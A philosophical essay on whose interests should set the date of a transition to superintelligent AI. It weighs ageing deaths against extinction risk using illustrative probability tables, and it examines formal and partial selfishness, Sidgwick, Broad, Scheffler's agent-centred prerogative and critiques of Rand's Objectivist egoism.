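# Self-interest and the timing of a transformative technology: formal selfishness, partial selfishness and their critics

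## Whose interests should set the date of a technological transition

The timing of a technological transition is a problem in ethics. A transition here means the arrival of a technology that could end ageing and permanently change human life, or cause human extinction. The usual candidate is artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any human being. People who expect such a technology disagree about how soon it should come, partly because they disagree about whose lives should count in choosing the date, and in particular about whether people may give weight to their own chance of living to see it.

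### Speed and safety

People who die before the transition miss whatever it brings. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2000), a manifesto for people who wanted to hasten smarter-than-human intelligence, put the world's losses at 150,000 deaths a day. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), a regularly updated Our World in Data page, gives 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 173,000 a day. Both figures cover every cause of death, so a cure for ageing alone would not bring them to zero. Still, at the present rate, 63 million more people die before the transition for each year it is delayed, and Ritchie and Mathieu expect the annual number to rise as the world's population ages.

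One argument for waiting is that a technology powerful enough to end ageing may also be powerful enough to kill everyone, and people who build it later may know better how to prevent that. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it accumulates. Surgery could kill the patient at once or give them many healthy years, and a more skilful surgeon may become available if they wait. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette, because a heart patient who declines surgery is still in danger, unlike someone who declines to play roulette.

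The trade-off exists only if waiting improves safety, and in 2000 Yudkowsky thought it would not. He argued that someone would eventually build a superintelligence whatever safeguards were in place. Delay would leave humanity with the same options, and many people then alive would die of old age in the meantime. All four of his grandparents were living, and he wanted them to stay alive. He also feared a war fought with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale, and wanted a superintelligence to arrive before such weapons were built. He thought that enforcing a delay would drive the work into secret programmes run by rogue states or terrorists.

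Yudkowsky has since moved from favoring haste to favoring prohibition. He and Nate Soares, Bostrom's main opponents in 2026, call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person can make that change by revising their estimate of the danger, without changing whose lives they count. Two people who agree on the danger can also want different dates because they count different lives.

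### What "Singularity" meant

Earlier writers called the transition "the Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word for the creation of entities more intelligent than humans and for the break in history that would follow. He thought this could happen through computers or large networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biological improvement of the human brain. By any of these routes, smarter minds would speed up technical progress, including the creation of even smarter minds on a shorter time scale. Vinge thought existing models of the future would stop working beyond the Singularity.

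Some of the people who took up the idea were transhumanists, who favour using technology to overcome human biological limits. Extropianism was a strongly individualist form of transhumanism, and Yudkowsky said his own position grew out of both. He noted that some people used "Singularity" more loosely, for any drastic global change that accelerating technology might bring. Like Vinge, he considered superhuman intelligence the essential part.

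Their hope of escaping old age rested on two premises. The first was that if superhuman minds could do in years what would have taken human scientists millennia, a cure for ageing might soon follow the first such mind. The second was that this mind would arrive soon enough to help people already alive. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and someone aged 30 in 1993 would be only 67 at the later date. He wrote that in the best case immortality, or at least a life as long as the universe could support, would be "achievable". Yudkowsky held out the same prospect to every human being, but did not promise it.

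Neither man thought a good outcome certain. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible results and doubted that any government could stop the process, because each advance in automation gives its owner too large a competitive advantage. Not everyone who liked the idea expected to benefit personally. In a comment on Vinge's paper, the novelist David Brin (1998) imagined near immortality for people's children, or perhaps their grandchildren. That would be too late for Brin's own generation, so a person who shares his guess has no selfish reason to hurry.

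### Three claims about self-interest

People who hear someone say "I want it soon because I do not want to die" tend to call this egoism, but that word covers three separate claims.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) defines psychological egoism as the thesis that each person has only one ultimate aim, his or her own welfare. A psychological egoist can allow that people help one another, but only as a means to their own good. The standard counterexample is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist may answer that the soldier could not have lived with the guilt of holding back. That might be true of some soldiers, but nothing suggests that it is true of all. The egoist may also answer that the soldier did what he most wanted to do, but this makes the thesis trivial, because by that standard he is just as selfish as a soldier who pushes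 someone else onto the grenade.

In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Batson, people who felt strong empathy for a sufferer helped no less when they could easily escape the distress of watching, and no less when they believed that nobody would find out. Gregory Kavka's weaker thesis, "predominant egoism", is compatible with all this evidence. It holds that people seldom act unselfishly, and that when they do, it is usually because a small sacrifice brings others a large gain, or because the beneficiaries are family, friends or favourite causes.

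Ethical egoism is a claim about what is right. According to the ethical egoist, a person morally ought to do something if, and only if, and because, it best serves that person's own interests. Such an egoist will often behave much like anyone else, since people who break promises soon find that nobody will make agreements with them. But this argument from cooperation reaches only as far as other people's power to reward or retaliate. People who do not yet exist have no such power over anyone now alive, so an ethical egoist choosing a date for the transition has no reason of this kind to consider them. (Whether they might matter to the egoist in some other way depends on what the egoist's interests include.)

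Rational egoism holds that it is irrational, whatever morality may require, to do anything but what best serves one's own interests. The competing instrumental theory of rationality says people ought to do whatever best satisfies their preferences, including preferences about others. For example, a grandmother might accept a later transition, which she would probably not live to see, so that her grandchildren face less danger. If the choice really reduces her own welfare, a rational egoist must call her irrational, but an instrumentalist need not. Most people would side with the instrumentalist.

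Rational egoists also face a charge of arbitrariness. Someone who proposed to maximise the welfare of blue-eyed people would have to justify that choice, and so, it seems, would someone who proposed to maximise the welfare of one person. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and that each of us is concerned with his own existence in a way he is not concerned with anyone else's. Utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare no matter whose it is, can agree that people are distinct and still ask why that should determine what anyone has reason to do.

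Refuting one of the three claims does not necessarily refute the others. Some egoists have argued from the psychological claim to the ethical one, reasoning that a rule nobody could be motivated to follow cannot be a moral rule. The evidence against psychological egoism undermines that argument, but ethical egoism can still be defended on other grounds. A person who thinks their own survival should count for something in the choice of a date needs only the premise, much weaker than any of the three claims, that their own life gives them a reason it does not give everyone else.

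### Reasons and odds

Philosophers call a reason of that sort agent-relative because it refers back to the person who has it. An agent-neutral reason makes no such reference and is the same for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a telephone call. Suppose I have a reason to ring a friend because the call would make her happy. The reason is agent-neutral if all that matters is making someone happy, and I would then have just as much reason to ring a stranger whom the call would please equally. If it matters that she is my friend, the reason is agent-relative.

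"An early transition would save my life" is an agent-relative reason, while "an early transition would save a life" is an agent-neutral one. A utilitarian, whose reasons are all agent-neutral, counts his own death once, as one of some 8.2 billion possible deaths. An egoist counts his own death, and other people's only as far as they affect him. Many positions lie between these two, because agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. For example, "it would be good for my children" is also an agent-relative reason.

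Agent-relative reasons also allow two people to have conflicting reasons without either being mistaken. Suppose two people each have an interest in going to a hockey game, and only one seat remains. Under egoism, each should take the seat, and the theory has no neutral ranking of the two outcomes to settle who gets it. The timing of a transition is similar, because there is one date for everybody and people's interests may favor different dates.

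Nobody knows whether a transition will go well, so any comparison of dates also has to account for probabilities. The usual method is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Bostrom's heart patient can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Without surgery she will live 5 years. Surgery has a 30% chance of immediate death and a 70% chance of 20 more years, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 20 = 14 years. By that measure she should have the operation.

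She might reasonably hesitate, because expected value in years gives the twentieth year the same weight as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, although the expected number of years is the same either way. Someone who values later years less can give them lower weights in the sum, but the answer then depends partly on those weights, and people may disagree about them.

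### Mine, ours or everyone's

The date of a technological transition could be chosen to serve the interests of whoever is choosing, of everyone now alive, or of everyone who might ever live. Someone who takes the second option, the person-affecting view, judges an outcome by what it does to particular people who already exist. The third is the impersonal view, on which the good of possible future people counts as much as ours. Bostrom takes only the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and he warns in a preface to the forum version that a verdict on the best date all things considered would have to include other factors.

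The answers can conflict even when everybody accepts the same facts. Suppose that a transition today would carry a 20% launch risk (the chance that it kills everyone), and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 15%. Over those ten years, a 70-year-old might have a 30% chance of dying and a 20-year-old a 1% chance. For the average person now alive, the chance is roughly 8%, if 63 million of 8.2 billion people die each year. The table shows each person's chance of taking part, which means living until the transition, surviving it, having access to its benefits and remaining oneself afterwards. The figures are for the simplified case in which everyone who survives the transition meets the last two conditions.

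| Whose interests | Chance of living ten more years | Chance of taking part, start now | Chance of taking part, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 70-year-old | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| The 20-year-old | 99% | 80% | 84% |
| The average person now alive | 92% | 80% | 78% |
| People not yet born | does not apply | 80% | 85% |

Each figure in the last row is the chance that humanity survives the transition, assuming nothing else destroys it during the ten years.

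The 70-year-old should want to start now, and the 20-year-old should want to wait. As a group, people now alive do slightly better by starting now, by just under two percentage points, or about 150 million people. Future generations do better with the delay, and if there are very many of them, a five-percentage-point increase in the chance that they exist may outweigh anything in the rows above.

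The numbers are made up, and small changes to them would reverse some of the results. If ten years of work cut the launch risk to 10% instead of 15%, the average person's chance after the delay would rise to 83%, making delay the better choice for them. The table also leaves out the ordinary years that people would enjoy while they waited. Those years hardly matter if life after the transition lasts some 1,400 years, Bostrom's estimate for people who keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, but they would make delay better for the average person if it lasted only a hundred. The result for the 70-year-old is much less sensitive to the assumptions. Even if the safety work removed the launch risk altogether, waiting would leave a 70% chance of taking part, against 80% if the launch happened today.

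So a 70-year-old who cares only about his own survival should refuse the delay, however well others use the time. But Bostrom observes that an old person with a beloved grandchild may prefer a slower timetable than narrow self-interest would suggest, and that younger people may want a faster one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. The grandparent's choice still counts as selfish under the definition called formal selfishness, which requires only that people's reasons rest on their own ends, whatever those ends are.

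## Formal selfishness and partial selfishness

A grandmother who accepts a later transition for her grandchildren's sake is selfish only in an unusual sense of the word. Yudkowsky described that sense in 2000, in an aside explaining why he was careful not to speak ill of selfishness. He wrote that several transhumanist philosophies were selfish at their foundations, but that this was "a very formal sort of 'selfishness'". Their adherents could properly take selfish pleasure in satisfying a charitable impulse. He thought only Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, would object. He did not share these philosophies, which he attributed to an overreaction against communism among admirers of technology and capitalism.

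### Two definitions

Formal selfishness is the condition that a person has a reason to do something only if doing it serves one of that person's own ends, which may be anything at all. Substantive selfishness is the condition that the person wants nothing for its own sake except his or her own welfare. A man who gives money to a hospital because he wants strangers to recover meets the formal condition but not the substantive one. If he gives only because he will enjoy seeing his name over the door, he meets both.

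The formal condition is permissive, but it conflicts with the common belief that everyone has some reason to prevent a stranger's death, whether or not they care about the stranger. On the formal view, a man who cares nothing for strangers has no such reason. This puts formal selfishness close to the instrumental theory of rationality.

Yudkowsky's example of charity could fall under either definition. If the giver helps others only for the pleasure it brings her, she is substantively selfish. If she wants other people to do well, and the pleasure comes as a result, she is selfish only in the formal sense. The difference matters a good deal for timing, because many of the people who would benefit from a delay will live after the chooser is dead. For example, a 90-year-old woman who expects to die before any transition may want her grandchildren to be safe. A delay that protects them then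 serves her end, even though she will never see the result. If she wants only the comfort of believing they are safe, false reassurance would serve her end equally well.

### Wanting something and wanting it for oneself

People easily confuse the formal sense of "selfish" with the ordinary one. The Anglican moral philosopher Joseph Butler identified this mistake in *Fifteen Sermons* (1726), while considering the idea that people act only from self-love. He granted that every affection a man has, even love of his neighbour, is his own affection, and that the pleasure of satisfying it is his own pleasure. If that were enough to make it self-love, no creature could ever act from anything else. But then people would need new words to distinguish a man who coolly works out what will benefit him from one who ruins himself to take revenge on an enemy or to help a friend. Butler thought the two men's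 actions had nothing in common except that each man follows an inclination of his own.

Butler distinguished self-love from other desires by what each desire is for. Self-love is a general desire for one's own happiness, and a person moved by it wants other things only as means to that happiness. Hunger, ambition, friendship and revenge are "particular affections", each directed at something outside the person. Butler argued that a person with self-love and no other desire would have nothing to enjoy. Eating food is more pleasant than swallowing a stone, for example, only because people have an appetite for food and none for stones. He concluded that benevolence is no more opposed to self-love than ambition or a love of the arts is. He accepted that the same is true of hatred, and that a man who destroys himself to hurt an enemy is as disinterested as one who does it to save a friend.

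The American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1978) put the objection in logical form in *Psychological Egoism*. By definition, every voluntary action comes from a motive of the agent's own. It does not follow that every such motive is selfish, because that is a factual claim about human beings and cannot be derived from a definition. Whether a motive is selfish depends on its aim, and having a desire does not make the agent its object.

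An egoist may reply that people feel satisfaction when they get what they want, so satisfaction must be what they were after. Feinberg answers with a story, possibly apocryphal, about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln had been telling a fellow passenger in a coach that all men do good from selfishness when he stopped the coach and ran back to lift some drowning piglets out of the mud. Asked where the selfishness came in, he said that he would have had no peace of mind all day if he had driven on. But a man who cared nothing for the pigs could have driven on peacefully, so Lincoln's relief depended on his already wanting something besides relief. If the egoist insists that people desire *only* satisfaction, Feinberg asks what the satisfaction is of. It must be the satisfaction of their desires, but on the egoist's view those are themselves desires for satisfaction, so the same question arises again.

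Both writers were attacking psychological egoism, and a formal egoist can accept every step of their argument. Butler allowed that "every one is at liberty to use words as he pleases", and Yudkowsky put his "selfishness" in quotation marks. But a formal egoist cannot draw conclusions from the word "selfish". "I am selfish, like any rational person, so I want the transition soon" is a bad argument, because the premise is plausible only in the formal sense of the word and the conclusion requires the substantive one.

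### One choice, several ends

Suppose that two years of safety work would cut the launch risk from 20% to 19%, and the woman making the choice has a 4% chance of dying in those two years. On the same simplifying assumption as before, her chance of taking part is 0.80 if the transition starts now. If she waits, it is 0.96 × 0.81, or about 0.78. For people not yet born, the delay raises the chance from 0.80 to 0.81.

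Someone whose only end is her own survival has reason to start now. If her only end is that humanity should have a future, she has reason to wait. If she hates humanity enough to want it dead whatever happens to her, she has reason to start now, while the launch risk is higher. If she does not care whether she or anyone else survives, she may have no reason to prefer either date. She would count as formally selfish in all four cases, so the date she has reason to prefer depends on her ends and the odds, not on formal selfishness alone.

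The case of the woman who hates humanity also shows what is hard to accept about the formal view. Most people would say that she has a reason to spare the human race however she feels about it. A formal egoist can say only that she would have one if her ends were different. He can correctly add that almost everyone else has excellent reasons to stop her, but that doesn't change her own reasons.

### Giving one's own welfare extra weight

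Many people who hope to live until the transition also care about what it does to everyone else. "Partial selfishness" is a descriptive label for their position rather than the name of a school, and a simple formula makes it precise:

value of an outcome = w × own good + (1 − w) × others' good

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the person is substantively selfish. At w = 0 she values her own welfare only as a means to other people's, though she may still look after herself. For example, a doctor with w = 0 might want very much to live because her patients need her.

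The value of w can describe how much a person actually cares about herself, or it can set a moral limit on how far she may favour herself, whatever her feelings. On the first reading, a formally selfish person could have any w. People who disagree about "how selfish to be" about the transition are usually arguing about the limit, since someone's actual feelings are a matter of fact.

Return to the woman with the 4% chance of dying. Let "others" mean only future people for now, and count each side's stake as one unit: one for her taking part, and one for humanity having a future. Starting now is worth 0.80 whatever her w, because both terms of the formula contain the same probability. The value of waiting is

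0.7776w + 0.81(1 − w) = 0.81 − 0.0324w

This is more than 0.80 only if w is below 0.01 / 0.0324, or about 0.31. She loses 2.24 percentage points by waiting and future people gain one, so she should accept the delay only if she gives their stake more than 2.24 times the weight of her own.

At a threshold of 0.31, someone who splits her concern equally, with w = 0.5, would refuse the delay. The threshold may seem low, but an equal split here gives one life as much weight as the entire human future, which is hardly what most people mean by treating others as equals.

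### How large is the other stake?

The threshold of 0.31 depends on counting each side's stake as one unit. If her stake is 1 and the future stake is K, waiting is better when (1 − w) × 0.01 × K is greater than w × 0.0224, which means that w must be below K / (K + 2.24).

| Size of the future stake (K) | She should accept the delay if w is below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 2.24 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
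| 1,000 | 0.998 |
| 8.2 billion | 0.9999999997 |

The last row counts future people by number. It is based on a single future generation as large as the present population, in which each member has as much at stake as she does. If there are many such generations, the threshold is even closer to 1.

A person's w therefore means very little until she says what the units are, and the same is true of a claim to be "30% selfish" about the transition. A woman who is exactly undecided about the delay could describe the same preferences as w = 0.31 if she counts the future as one unit, or as w = 0.82 if she counts it as ten.

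One way to measure how much more a person values her own life than a stranger's is to look at the risks she would take to save one. Suppose she would accept at most a 1% risk of her own death to save a stranger's life for certain. She then values her own life as much as 100 strangers' lives. If future people count as strangers do, her loss from the delay equals 2.24 strangers' lives, and the delay gains 0.01 of a life for each future person. She should accept it if there will be more than 224 future people. Someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk for a stranger should still accept the delay if there will be more than 2.24 million. So if each additional person counts equally, any ordinary degree of partial selfishness leads to the same choice as no selfishness.

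The calculation treats a future person's failure to exist as a loss comparable to a stranger's death. Someone who takes the person-affecting view rejects that comparison, so for her K is zero, and she should refuse the delay at any w above zero unless the sum includes other living people. Another way to resist the conclusion is to go back to treating the future of humanity as one cause among several, with a fixed share of one's concern. People often write wills this way, leaving a third of their money to a charity without asking how many people it serves. But anyone who does so here must give the survival of a hundred billion people no more weight than the survival of a thousand.

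### Sidgwick and Broad

The formula assumes a rate at which a person can trade her own good against other people's. Sidgwick could not find one. He concluded that it is reasonable to pursue one's own greatest happiness and also reasonable to pursue the greatest happiness of all, and he called this conflict between egoism and utilitarianism the dualism of practical reason. He thought that something like a just God who rewarded virtue could reconcile the two principles. Uemiya (2007), a Japanese study of the economist F. Y. Edgeworth, reports that Sidgwick's contemporary Alfred Barratt saw no conflict because he accepted only the egoistic principle.

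In terms of the formula, Sidgwick accepted both w = 1 and w = 0 and had no argument for anything in between. For the woman with the 4% risk, w = 1 means starting now and w = 0 means waiting, and he could not have told her which was more reasonable. In practice, most people settle on some compromise. But if Sidgwick was right, their only justification for choosing a particular value of w is that they find it comfortable, and a small change in that value can reverse the choice of date.

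The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad started from ordinary morality instead. Most people think that they have duties to promote other people's good, and that these duties are stronger towards those connected with them, such as their children, parents, friends and benefactors. Broad called this view self-referential altruism. It is altruistic because the duties are owed to others, and self-referential because their strength depends on how those others are connected to the person who has the duties.

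A formula that represents a view like Broad's needs more than two terms, and the extra terms can change the date. Suppose the woman gives 20% of the weight to herself and 80% to the future, again counted as one unit. The value of waiting is 0.2 × 0.7776 + 0.8 × 0.81, or about 0.804, so she should wait. Now suppose she has an elderly mother with a 15% chance of dying within two years. The delay lowers her mother's chance of taking part from 0.80 to 0.85 × 0.81, or about 0.69. If the woman moves 10% of the weight from the future to her mother, the value of waiting falls to about 0.791, and she should start now. She is no more selfish than before, since her own share is still 20%. If she had moved that 10% to a healthy young daughter instead, she should still wait. An observer may find it hard to tell whether a person is in a hurry for her mother's sake or her own.

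### Scheffler's prerogative

Samuel Scheffler (1994), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, proposed a limit on what morality can demand. Consequentialists hold that people should always do whatever has the best overall outcome, counting everyone's interests equally. Scheffler objected that this leaves people no room to care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value. His agent-centred prerogative lets each person give more weight to her own interests. She may choose a worse outcome if it is worse by no more than some fixed multiple of the sacrifice the better outcome would require of her.

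For the two-year delay, the multiple M that she needs in order to start now depends on the size of the future stake. If the stake is one unit, starting now is better overall, and she needs no special permission. If it is ten units, waiting is better overall by 0.1 − 0.0224 = 0.0776 but leaves her 0.0224 worse off, and she may still start now if M is at least about 3.5. If the stake is 1,000 units, she needs an M of about 445, and with 8.2 billion future people counted one by one, she needs about 3.7 billion. Scheffler gave no figure for M, and treated its size as a question that any satisfactory version of the prerogative would have to answer. He did intend the prerogative to stop people from pursuing their own projects regardless of the consequences, and an M in the billions would hardly do that.

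Scheffler's prerogative is a permission, whereas the formula usually recommends one date for a given w. The woman may start now if the multiple allows it, but she may also wait, because Scheffler held that bringing about the best outcome is always permissible. An old person who gives up her own chance for the sake of later generations does more than morality requires.

Scheffler rejected a simpler arrangement in which people serve the general good for, say, half the time and do whatever they like for the rest. This would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would place no moral limit on the egoist. A similar objection applies to people who weigh everyone's interests fairly in daily life but treat their own survival as a private matter in which nobody else's interests count. If the prerogative lets people give extra weight to their own survival, it does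 so by the same multiple as for their other interests.

He also suggested that people who make promises or take on special obligations usually lose the prerogative towards those they are bound to. If so, an official who had promised to keep the public safe from a new technology would not be permitted to bring the date forward for the sake of her own health.

Bennett (1989), in *Two Departures from Consequentialism*, preferred to call this prerogative a "morality of personal concerns", because it extends to anything the agent naturally wants, including another person's good at her own expense. "Licence for selfishness" is therefore not quite the right name. On this reading, the prerogative resembles formal selfishness with a moral limit. The woman could use it to hurry for her mother's sake as readily as for her own.

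Scheffler argued that morality should allow such a permission because a moral theory has to acknowledge the natural independence of the personal point of view. Kagan (1982), in *Does consequentialism demand too much?*, examined this argument and two other defences of the freedom to pursue one's own projects, and found all three inadequate. People plainly care more about their own lives than an impartial observer would, but it takes a further argument to show that they are entitled to act on this when others stand to lose more than they do.

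Even if that argument can be made, large numbers outweigh any modest multiple, just as they outweighed w, because Scheffler's rule is proportional. If ten times as much good is at stake for others, the rule justifies asking for ten times the sacrifice. In *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997), Tim Mulgan raised a new objection to Scheffler's account and proposed a prerogative that is not proportional in this way.

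Two invented scales give some idea of how far from proportional a rule would have to be for an ordinary degree of selfishness to matter here. If the future stake grows with the square root of the number of people, 8.2 billion people count as about 90,000 units, and the woman should still wait unless her w is above 0.99997. If the stake starts at one unit for one person and gains one more with each tenfold increase in numbers, 8.2 billion people count as about 11 units and the threshold falls to 0.83. A moderately selfish person would still wait, but a very selfish one would not. However, on that scale, going from one future person to ten adds as much as going from one billion to ten billion, which few people would accept if they were choosing how many lives to save.

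Scheffler left open a different kind of limit: some sacrifices may be so great that morality can never require them, however much others stand to gain. Giving up one's life is an obvious candidate, but the delay would only lower the woman's chance of taking part by 2.24 percentage points. If a loss of that size were always too much to require, people could refuse many of the risks that firefighters and nurses in epidemics accept as part of their work. The limit would have more force for someone almost certain to die during the delay, because she would be giving up nearly her whole chance.

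## The Objectivist case for self-interest

Scheffler wanted morality to leave some room for self-interest. The novelist and philosopher Ayn Rand (1905–1982) went much further. Her philosophy, Objectivism, holds that people need a moral code only because they need to stay alive, and that the life each person has to look after is his own. Its best-known statement is John Galt's speech in her novel *Atlas Shrugged* (1957), but her main argument for egoism is in *The Objectivist Ethics*, a 1961 lecture published in *The Virtue of Selfishness* (Rand, 1964).

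Rand died eleven years before Vinge's paper on the Singularity appeared, so any application of her ethics to the timing of a transformative technology is someone else's inference. One obvious inference is that if a person's own life is the ultimate value, almost nothing could be worth more to that person than a technology that ends ageing. How far this holds depends on what Rand meant by "life", which her interpreters dispute.

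Rand's egoism is narrower than formal selfishness, which accepts whatever ends a person happens to have. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reprints, she denied that an action is good just because the person doing it expects to benefit. In her view, a robber tries to serve his own interests but is wrong about what they are. She also held that the person who acts must always be the one who benefits. Objectivism is therefore close to substantive selfishness, but it adds that people can be badly mistaken about their own welfare. This may also explain why Yudkowsky expected Objectivists to object when other transhumanists took selfish pleasure in charity.

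### The argument

Rand's reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A value is something one acts to gain or keep, so values exist only for a being that pursues goals and faces an alternative.
2. The one fundamental alternative is existence or non-existence, and only living things face it. Values therefore exist only for living things.
3. An organism's own life is its ultimate value. Whatever furthers that life is good for it, and whatever threatens it is bad.
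4. Plants and animals pursue their survival automatically, but human beings have to work out what they need. Their basic means of survival is reason, which they use by choice.
5. Each person should do whatever promotes what is valuable for himself.
6. The standard of morality is therefore "man's survival qua man", meaning survival as a human being, and the purpose of each person's morality is his own life.

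Rand stated all of these except the fifth. The philosopher Michael Huemer added that one as an unstated premise in *Critique of "The Objectivist Ethics"* because without it the argument covers only what is good for people, not what they should do.

Rand did not think anyone had a duty to live. Harry Binswanger, an Objectivist philosopher, explained this in a 1977 letter posted on the website Check Your Premises. On his account, the choice to live comes before morality, and every moral "must" depends on it. You must eat if you want to survive, and you must work if you want to eat. So a person who doesn't want to live until the transition does nothing wrong by Rand's standard.

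The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ayn Rand* (2010) raises a dilemma about whether people ought to choose life. If they ought to, Rand has derived one "ought" from another, although she claimed to derive it from facts. If they have no such obligation, her morality does not bind those who choose death, and a suicide bomber who has made that choice does no wrong in killing other people. By the same reasoning, someone who did not care whether he lived would do no wrong in starting a transition with a 90% launch risk. Formal selfishness had a similar problem, since it gave the woman who hates humanity no reason to spare it.

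### Does value depend on life?

To defend the link between life and value, Rand asked her audience to imagine a robot that moves and acts but that nothing can change, damage or destroy. She argued that it could have no values because it would have nothing to gain or lose.

Rand's example of an indestructible robot shows at most that a thing nobody can harm has no values. It does not show that values require life, since ordinary robots are not alive but can still break. In *On the Randian Argument* (1971), Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher at Harvard, went further and asked whether someone could program a machine to value states of affairs that make no difference to it. The article started a series of published replies, as Check Your Premises recounts. Huemer imagines an immortal, conscious robot that loves several people, enjoys classical music and believes that socialism is a great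 evil. It is hard to see why nothing could matter to such a robot. If Rand meant a robot without consciousness, Huemer agrees that it would have no values, but its lack of consciousness could explain that just as well as its indestructibility.

Binswanger replied that without reference to survival nobody could tell a goal from a mere effect. If the robot gathers stones into piles and leaves footprints as it walks, the piles and the footprints are both results of what it does, so being a result is not enough to make the piles its goal. He compared the robot to the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a noise. People call pumping the heart's function partly because it keeps the animal alive and the noise does not.

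That account is reasonable for hearts, which do not want anything. But a conscious robot that wanted piles and did not care about footprints would have piles as a goal simply because it wanted them. Binswanger ruled this out by treating desires as products of earlier value judgments, which have to be justified by their relation to life. Anyone who does not already accept Rand's theory of the emotions can reject that step.

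The robot does lack a welfare of its own, since nothing could make it better or worse off. But caring about something doesn't require a personal stake in it, since the 90-year-old woman in the earlier example can obviously care whether her grandchildren are safe after her death. So the thought experiment gives some support to the idea that only vulnerable beings have *interests*, but much less to the idea that all values come from the need to survive.

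### Is one's own life the ultimate value?

Nozick also argued that even if only living things can have values, life itself need not be one. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (2015), a hostile summary from Conjectures and Refutations, sets out his argument. Rand might connect the two claims by saying that having values is itself valuable, so anything it requires is valuable too. But people value a cure for cancer only because people get cancer, and that does not make cancer valuable. She might then restrict the principle to things that *all* values require. On her own account, though, all values require that their owner can be destroyed, so mortality would be a value.

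This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use Rand's argument to support ending death. Binswanger answered that Rand never relied on such a principle. In his reading, nothing is morally valuable in itself, not even life, and other things become valuable to a person who has chosen to live. He denied that such a person could spend free time on something unconnected with survival, because every activity uses energy and resources and therefore either helps or harms one's life. Even if an evening at the piano has some tiny effect on how long the pianist lives, it does not follow that she should decide whether to play by estimating that effect.

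Rand also offered biological evidence, claiming that the automatic functions of every organism, from an amoeba's feeding to the circulation of human blood, serve to maintain its life. Huemer points out that a bee dies when it stings a person and that the female praying mantis eats the male after mating. If an organism's ultimate value were what natural selection shaped it to do, that value would be copying its genes, and hardly anyone thinks people ought to live for that. Ari Armstrong, a sympathetic critic of Rand, also considered the biological claim easy to falsify, according to *Ari Armstrong's What's Wrong with Objectivist Ethics*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians review of his book.

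Huemer's most serious objection is that Rand's argument assumes its conclusion. It relies on the unstated premise that each person should promote what is valuable for himself, which is ethical egoism. An altruist could accept that life is the only thing good for anyone and decide to serve everyone's life. Nothing in Rand's account of life and value would show that he was wrong.

A defender can answer that, for Rand, nothing is good unless it is good *for* someone. On this view, my neighbour's life is good for my neighbour, and it is good for me only if it contributes to mine. Huemer says that she asserted this without arguing for it. Even if she was right, I might still have a reason to do what is good for my neighbour, and whether I do is what egoists and non-egoists disagree about.

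Nozick added that somebody might choose a different ultimate value, such as death, and try to produce as much of it as possible. Elliot Temple, in a discussion posted by Conjectures and Refutations, replied that anyone serious about maximising death in the universe would need spaceships, and so would have to support peace and capitalism for the next million years. The reply is partly a joke, but people with very different ends can need the same means for a long time. This is little help in choosing when to start a transition, because their ends may conflict immediately over that choice.

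### Survival or flourishing

Rand described "man's survival qua man" as the survival of a rational being over a whole lifetime, not merely physical survival. She said that someone willing to accept any terms to stay alive did not have this kind of survival. Readers have interpreted her view in several ways.

Survivalists take staying alive to be the final goal and treat morality and happiness as means to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the philosopher Tara Smith, who defended Rand's ethics in books published in 2000 and 2006, in this group. It also lists her among those who credit Rand with deriving "ought" from "is" by showing that a rational being who chooses to live needs morality for long-term survival. The survivalist reading appeals mainly because it fits the start of Rand's argument. If the alternative of existence or non-existence is the source of all values, one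 would expect continued existence to be the ultimate value.

Survival is a strange thing to value above everything else. If it were the highest value, Huemer observes, a hundred years of constant agony in prison would be better than ninety years of bliss. Morality also does not seem necessary for survival. Stalin and Mao lived long lives while many of the people around them did not, and in a dictatorship acting morally may shorten a person's life. Rand's heroes repeatedly risk death for things that make life worth living.

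Another group of readers takes the final goal to be happiness in Aristotle's sense of flourishing, a life of emotional fulfilment in worthwhile activities. Virtue is a necessary part of such a life. Douglas Den Uyl and Douglas Rasmussen, who replied to Nozick in 1978, belong to this group. Staff of Ra's *The telos of the Randian humanum* (2008), a blog post on their paper, calls their version of the argument more systematic than anything in Rand. It also says the argument equivocates about what the good life is.

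Huemer similarly objects that Rand's argument begins with life in the sense of not being dead and ends with the life "proper to a rational being". If "proper" means whatever keeps someone alive, she has added nothing, and the prisoner still counts as better off than the man who dies happy at ninety. If it means whatever suits man qua man, the definition is circular. If it means anything else, life is no longer the only standard.

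An Aristotelian can reply that every organism lives as a particular kind of thing, an oak as an oak and a human being as a human being, so "life" meant a certain kind of life from the beginning. This reply removes the equivocation but weakens the opening of the argument. The prisoner in agony exists but is not flourishing, so existence or non-existence cannot be the only alternative that matters to him.

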